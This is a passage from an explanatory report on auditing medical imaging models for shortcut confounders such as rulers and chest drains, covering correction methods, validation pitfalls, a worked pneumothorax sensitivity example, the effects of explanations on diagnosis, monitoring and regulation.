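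The ISIC results are harder to interpret. The simple classifier's overall accuracy of 98.2% is what a model would get by classifying every test image as benign. Its worst-group accuracy of zero may therefore reflect the rarity of melanoma more than reliance on rulers. SpurCon ranked the images slightly less well than the simple classifier, so much of its improvement could come from classifying more images as malignant. Also, the smallest test group had only 27 images.

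Finding the 40 images can take longer than labeling them. In the CheXpert data, only about 1.3% of the X-rays with no abnormal finding showed a device, so an auditor choosing at random would have to look at nearly 800 to find ten. Ranking the images with a CAV could shorten this search.

### Choosing settings with two validation images

Most correction methods have settings, such as the layer for the CAV or the strength λ, which developers choose by comparing results on a validation set. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, each small group had only two validation images, so a model's measured accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

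Suppose a developer tries 100 settings on the ruler dataset, and each produces a model that is right half the time in both small groups. Each model has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four validation images correctly, so about six of them would look perfect on those images. A much better model, right 90% of the time in these groups, would still miss at least one of the four images about a third of the time, so the developer could easily reject it in favor of a worse one that happened to get all four right.

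Validation results did not always identify the best setting. On Blond with one small group, P-ClArC had its best validation result at layer 1 but its best test result at layer 6. On Smiling with SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC reached only 57.0%, although one of its 20 highest-ranked settings would have done about as well as the model chosen with true labels. The correction could work with SpRAy's labels, but the mislabeled validation images led to the wrong choice of setting.

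Chance also explains some results that seem too good. On Squares with two small groups, RR-ClArC did seven points better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, even though the two sets of labels were almost identical.

RR-ClArC has many settings, and Delzer and Bender searched values of λ from 0.1 to 10 million. Group DRO had only one setting to tune, so there was less risk of picking a value that scored well by luck, which may be why its results were steadier. A developer with very few exceptions should therefore prefer a method with few settings and fix most of them in advance. To measure a group's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, the developer needs roughly 100 validation images from that group.

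### Testing the corrected model

The measurement used to make a correction is a poor test of whether it worked. RR-ClArC directly reduces sensitivity to the CAV, so low sensitivity afterward is expected. In Pahde and colleagues' skin model, TCAV no longer detected any sensitivity to the microscope circle, but inserting the circle still lowered accuracy from 86% to 76%. Conversely, after P-ClArC, the TCAV result for brightness hardly changed, although accuracy on brightened X-rays had risen from 44% to 76%.

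The developer should test predictions on patients whose images were not used to find the confounder, fit the CAV or choose the settings. Someone should label the confounder in these images by hand, because if SpRAy's labels guided both the correction and the test, the same labeling errors would affect both.

These images can then answer several questions:

- Does accuracy in each group improve, including the groups that were already doing well?
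- Does inserting or removing the artifact still change predictions? The test should include versions that the correction didn't use, such as rulers of another color.
- Does accuracy fall on images without the artifact? This would suggest damage to valid features.
- What happens when the correlation is reversed? In the disentanglement benchmark, the uncorrected X-ray model had an AUC of 0.79 both on the original test set and on one with no correlation between sex and diagnosis. Only the reversed test, with an AUC of 0.46, exposed the problem.

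A model that passes all these tests relies less on the known confounder, but it may have switched to another. The benchmark paper warns about this, citing DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 models, which had several cues available at once. A model that no longer uses the printed markers could still use the patient's position. The developer therefore needs to audit the corrected model again, preferably with a different method from the one that found the original fault. For example, if clustering revealed the markers, dermatologists or radiologists might find a cue that clustering missed by comparing generated images.

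## How should an audit affect the decision to use a clinical model?

If a model relies on a confounder, its developer can retrain it. A hospital that bought the model usually can't, but it can decide whether to use the model, for which patients, and with what safeguards. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes options for both developers and hospitals. It also recommends treating a correct prediction as an error if the model clearly reached it in a flawed way, because similar cases are likely to go wrong later. A shortcut can therefore justify action before it has caused a wrong diagnosis.

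Whether to use the model should depend on how much it relies on the confounder, how much harm the likely error would do, and how often the confounder and the disease will occur without each other at the new site.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using the model | The likely error is dangerous, and staff can neither catch it nor identify the affected patients beforehand | Error rate in the affected patients; the harm of working without the model |
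| Correct and re-test | The developer can change the data or the model | Proof that changing the confounder changes predictions; results on new patients after the correction |
| Restrict use | Staff can recognize the affected patients or images before the model runs | Good results in the remaining patients; a safe alternative for the others |
| Proceed with monitoring | Reliance is small, or the error is minor and easy to catch | Error rates for each group; a way to learn the true diagnoses; a limit at which use stops |

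A change in routine is sometimes enough to fix a problem that an audit finds. If surgical ink causes false alarms, staff can photograph moles before marking them. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest standardizing or removing the side markers on chest X-rays. They also warn that excluding a group of patients may leave that group with worse care, and that suddenly withdrawing a model can do harm.

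Liu and colleagues' main example is an audit of a model that detects hip fractures. The auditor scored each risk from 1 to 4 for both severity and frequency. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. They use such scores only to decide which risks to examine first, and advise against setting a score below which a model counts as safe.

The auditor noticed that many of the model's errors involved abnormal bones or joints, so the team labeled all such cases in the test data. The error rate was 50% in these cases and 2.5% overall. The team proposed monitoring these patients further and, if the problem was confirmed, possibly excluding people with deformed hips from the model's intended use. This restriction is practical only if staff can recognize the deformity before the model runs.

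### A pneumothorax model that relies on chest drains

Suppose a hospital wants a model to check chest X-rays and move likely cases of pneumothorax to the front of the radiologist's queue. In the developer's test data, 80% of pneumothorax patients already have a chest drain. At the chosen threshold, the model detects 90% of the cases with a drain and 50% of those without. Its sensitivity, the share of all cases it detects, is

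sensitivity = q · s₁ + (1 − q) · s₀

Here q is the share of pneumothorax patients who have a drain, s₁ is the sensitivity for patients with a drain, and s₀ is the sensitivity for those without. In the test data, the overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. In the emergency department, patients have no drain when they arrive, so q is 0 and the sensitivity is 50%. If the department sees 200 pneumothorax cases a year, a hospital relying on the 82% figure would expect the model to miss 36 of them, but it would miss 100.

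A missed diagnosis is most dangerous in these untreated patients. The model could even delay their treatment if the same queue contains X-rays from the wards, because it would move patients who already have drains ahead of them.

The overall AUC of the real model discussed at the start, which Liu and colleagues give as 0.87, hid the same weakness.

The decisive test measures the model's sensitivity on X-rays taken before anyone inserted a drain, using the threshold the hospital would use. It also measures the false alarm rate in emergency patients without a pneumothorax. AUC could show little sign of a failure at that threshold, as in the study of surgical ink. The hip fracture audit found that sensitivity dropped at the threshold chosen in advance, and the editorial *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) lists this drop among the barriers to clinical use.

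The test also needs enough patients. Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 80%. If the model detects 18 of 20 untreated cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the true sensitivity could still be below 80%. If it detects 90 of 100, the interval is about 83% to 94%, and the model meets the requirement.

A low result wouldn't prove that drains are the cause, because doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and small ones are harder to see. The hospital can decide without knowing the cause, since a model that misses half of the untreated cases is unsuitable for emergency patients either way. But the developer needs to know the cause to fix the model. Rebalancing the training data could help if the model relies on drains, but if small cases are simply hard to detect, the developer may need more examples of them or sharper images.

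Restricting the model to wards where most pneumothorax patients have drains would raise its measured sensitivity but wouldn't make it useful. The staff already know that these patients have had a pneumothorax. They need to know whether the lung has expanded again, and a model that responds to the drain would keep reporting a pneumothorax after the lung had expanded. The hospital should not use this model until the developer has corrected it and it has passed the test on untreated patients.

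### Would a doctor catch the error?

A hospital might instead keep the model and rely on doctors to notice its mistakes, perhaps with the help of a heatmap for each prediction. A doctor sees the explanation for one patient and has to make a decision, whereas an auditor compares explanations from many patients and can check a suspicion by editing images. If the model misses a pneumothorax, the heatmap explains a "normal" result and may give the doctor no reason to look at the collapsed lung.

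In the 2025 preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues tested how explanations affect people's diagnoses. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI model was right about ten images and wrong about two. Participants saw either the prediction and its confidence alone, or the prediction with a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. With AI help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points.

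| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

People followed the AI most when it came with a written explanation, whether or not the AI was right, so the overall gain depended on how often it was right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, written explanations would do more harm than good once its accuracy fell below about 61%. A model that relies on a shortcut can easily be less accurate than that for patients in whom the shortcut fails.

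The written explanations also couldn't be trusted to reveal a shortcut. GPT-4V wrote them for predictions made by a different model. When that model mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's features as signs of melanoma. It could presumably also cite the mole's features when the prediction was based on a ruler.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors named the three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 images. Their first choice was correct in 11.5% of cases without AI, and with AI this rose by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy. The doctors were rarely right without AI and so had few correct answers to lose, which weakens Xu and colleagues' interpretation of this result as resilience. Better evidence for the role of expertise is that 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than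 the doctors did.

Clinicians' accuracy in the study rose most with the prediction alone, by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 with a written explanation, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Zewe's MIT account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, still reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) found that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 points compared with AI support alone. The effect of explanations may therefore depend on the doctor's specialty and the type of explanation.

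Doctors also seemed to defer more when they saw the AI's answer and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis. The share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher. This measure is rough because it depends on the two or three images per doctor that the AI got wrong. The order also made no significant difference to final accuracy. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which seems sensible for a model with a known weakness because it preserves an independent opinion.

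The experiments measured diagnoses and did not test whether anyone noticed a shortcut, so they give a hospital no reason to replace an audit with heatmaps on the doctor's screen.

### Monitoring a model in use

Before using a model, a hospital can test it on data from its own patients. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* describes tests on a representative local dataset with difficult cases added. For the pneumothorax model, the difficult cases would be untreated patients. The hospital needs to keep checking after deployment, because a new scanner or a change in routine can alter how often a confounder appears.

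Monitoring requires knowing the true diagnoses, which hospitals often don't routinely collect for this purpose. Liu and colleagues suggest using adverse event reports and user feedback, though they recognize that these are incomplete. In the pneumothorax example, staff could compare the model's output with the radiologists' final reports. With about 17 emergency cases a month, a model with 50% sensitivity would miss about eight, and one with 90% would miss about two. A fault this large would be noticeable within a month or two, but a fall from 90% to 80% could take much longer to detect.

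The hospital should set in advance what Liu and colleagues call a hard stop threshold, a minimum performance below which staff immediately take the model out of use. This avoids an argument about whether a bad month justifies withdrawing the model. For a model with a suspected shortcut, the threshold should apply to performance in the vulnerable group, not to overall accuracy.

Other measures can reveal problems that AUC misses. *Toward universal representations of the living* cites kidney injury models that still ranked patients well while their predicted probabilities became less accurate. It recommends regularly checking these probabilities, the number of alerts and the net benefit to patients. It also proposes probing a model's embeddings for information about the hospital or scanner, though such a probe doesn't measure how much the model relies on that information.

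*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* points out that current monitoring methods mostly detect that something has changed, and that less effort goes into finding the cause. A hospital may then switch a system off without anyone trying to correct it. Clustering and attribution maps could help by suggesting what the new errors have in common.

### What guidance and law ask for

In the audit that Liu and colleagues propose, auditors review the model's errors for common features, compare its performance across subgroups, and change the inputs to see what makes it fail. The subgroups should include images with artifacts of care, such as chest drains and skin markings, even if someone has to label them first. Explanation methods and clustering are optional aids to exploration, and Liu and colleagues don't consider them strong enough to assess risk on their own.

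They also give low priority to obtaining the full training data, because errors on training images are often poor predictors of errors in use. This makes sense for a hospital testing a finished product. But without the training images, the hospital can't search them for confounders, so it depends on the developer to do so and report the results.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the STANDING Together recommendations, which more than 350 people from 58 countries helped to develop. Eighteen of the 29 recommendations concern how to document a dataset. Its creators should describe known or expected biases, labels at high risk of bias, and how they combined data from different sources. The other 11 are for people who use the data, who should measure performance in groups chosen in advance, search for other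 groups in which the model does worse, and plan how to manage the risks.

Alderman and colleagues mention clustering as one way to find unexpected groups, but they don't recommend explanation methods. Their recommendations mainly concern patient groups, such as those defined by age or ethnicity. A correlation between rulers and melanoma would still belong in the documentation as a known source of bias.

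Documentation written when a dataset is released can't include shortcuts that researchers discover later. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) proposes a continuously updated record. Its demonstration links 16 datasets to 24 later findings and additions, including evidence of shortcuts. It doesn't yet have a system for checking the quality of contributions.

*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* lists mistakes in validating AI for surgical video, compiled with the help of 92 experts, and recommends best practices. One mistake is to average performance over a whole operation, which can hide poor results in its most important phases. The paper also describes polyp detection systems that did well on detection metrics, but a randomized trial in community practice found no improvement in detecting clinically relevant growths. So even a model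 that doesn't rely on a shortcut may not help patients.

In the United States, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers AI devices from development through use and advises manufacturers on addressing bias. In July 2026 it was still a draft on the FDA's B-list, the lower-priority list of guidance to finalize. FDA guidance isn't binding, so it doesn't require manufacturers to use explanation methods.

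The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies more directly to corrections. A manufacturer can describe planned changes in its original application and later make them without applying again for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Retraining a model to remove a shortcut could therefore be quick if the plan covers it. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

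Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. A confounder that makes a model miss melanomas seems to be such a bias. The article doesn't prescribe a method, so developers can comply without using explanation methods.

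The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The August 2028 date applies to medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, which include most diagnostic software.

### Have audits changed products?

Well-documented public cases are rare. The hip fracture audit led to specific proposals, but it examined a model before clinical use. Alderman and colleagues describe an algorithm for allocating healthcare that underestimated how ill Black patients were, because its developers had used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. Reformulating the algorithm could reduce the bias once researchers had found the problem. However, the fault was in the choice of label, and the example doesn't involve a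 search for image confounders.

In neither example did an explanation method reveal a shortcut in a product already in use that the manufacturer then corrected. Manufacturers may have made such corrections privately, since they have little commercial reason to publish their products' faults. The public record therefore can't show how often audits lead to changes, or whether those changes have helped patients.
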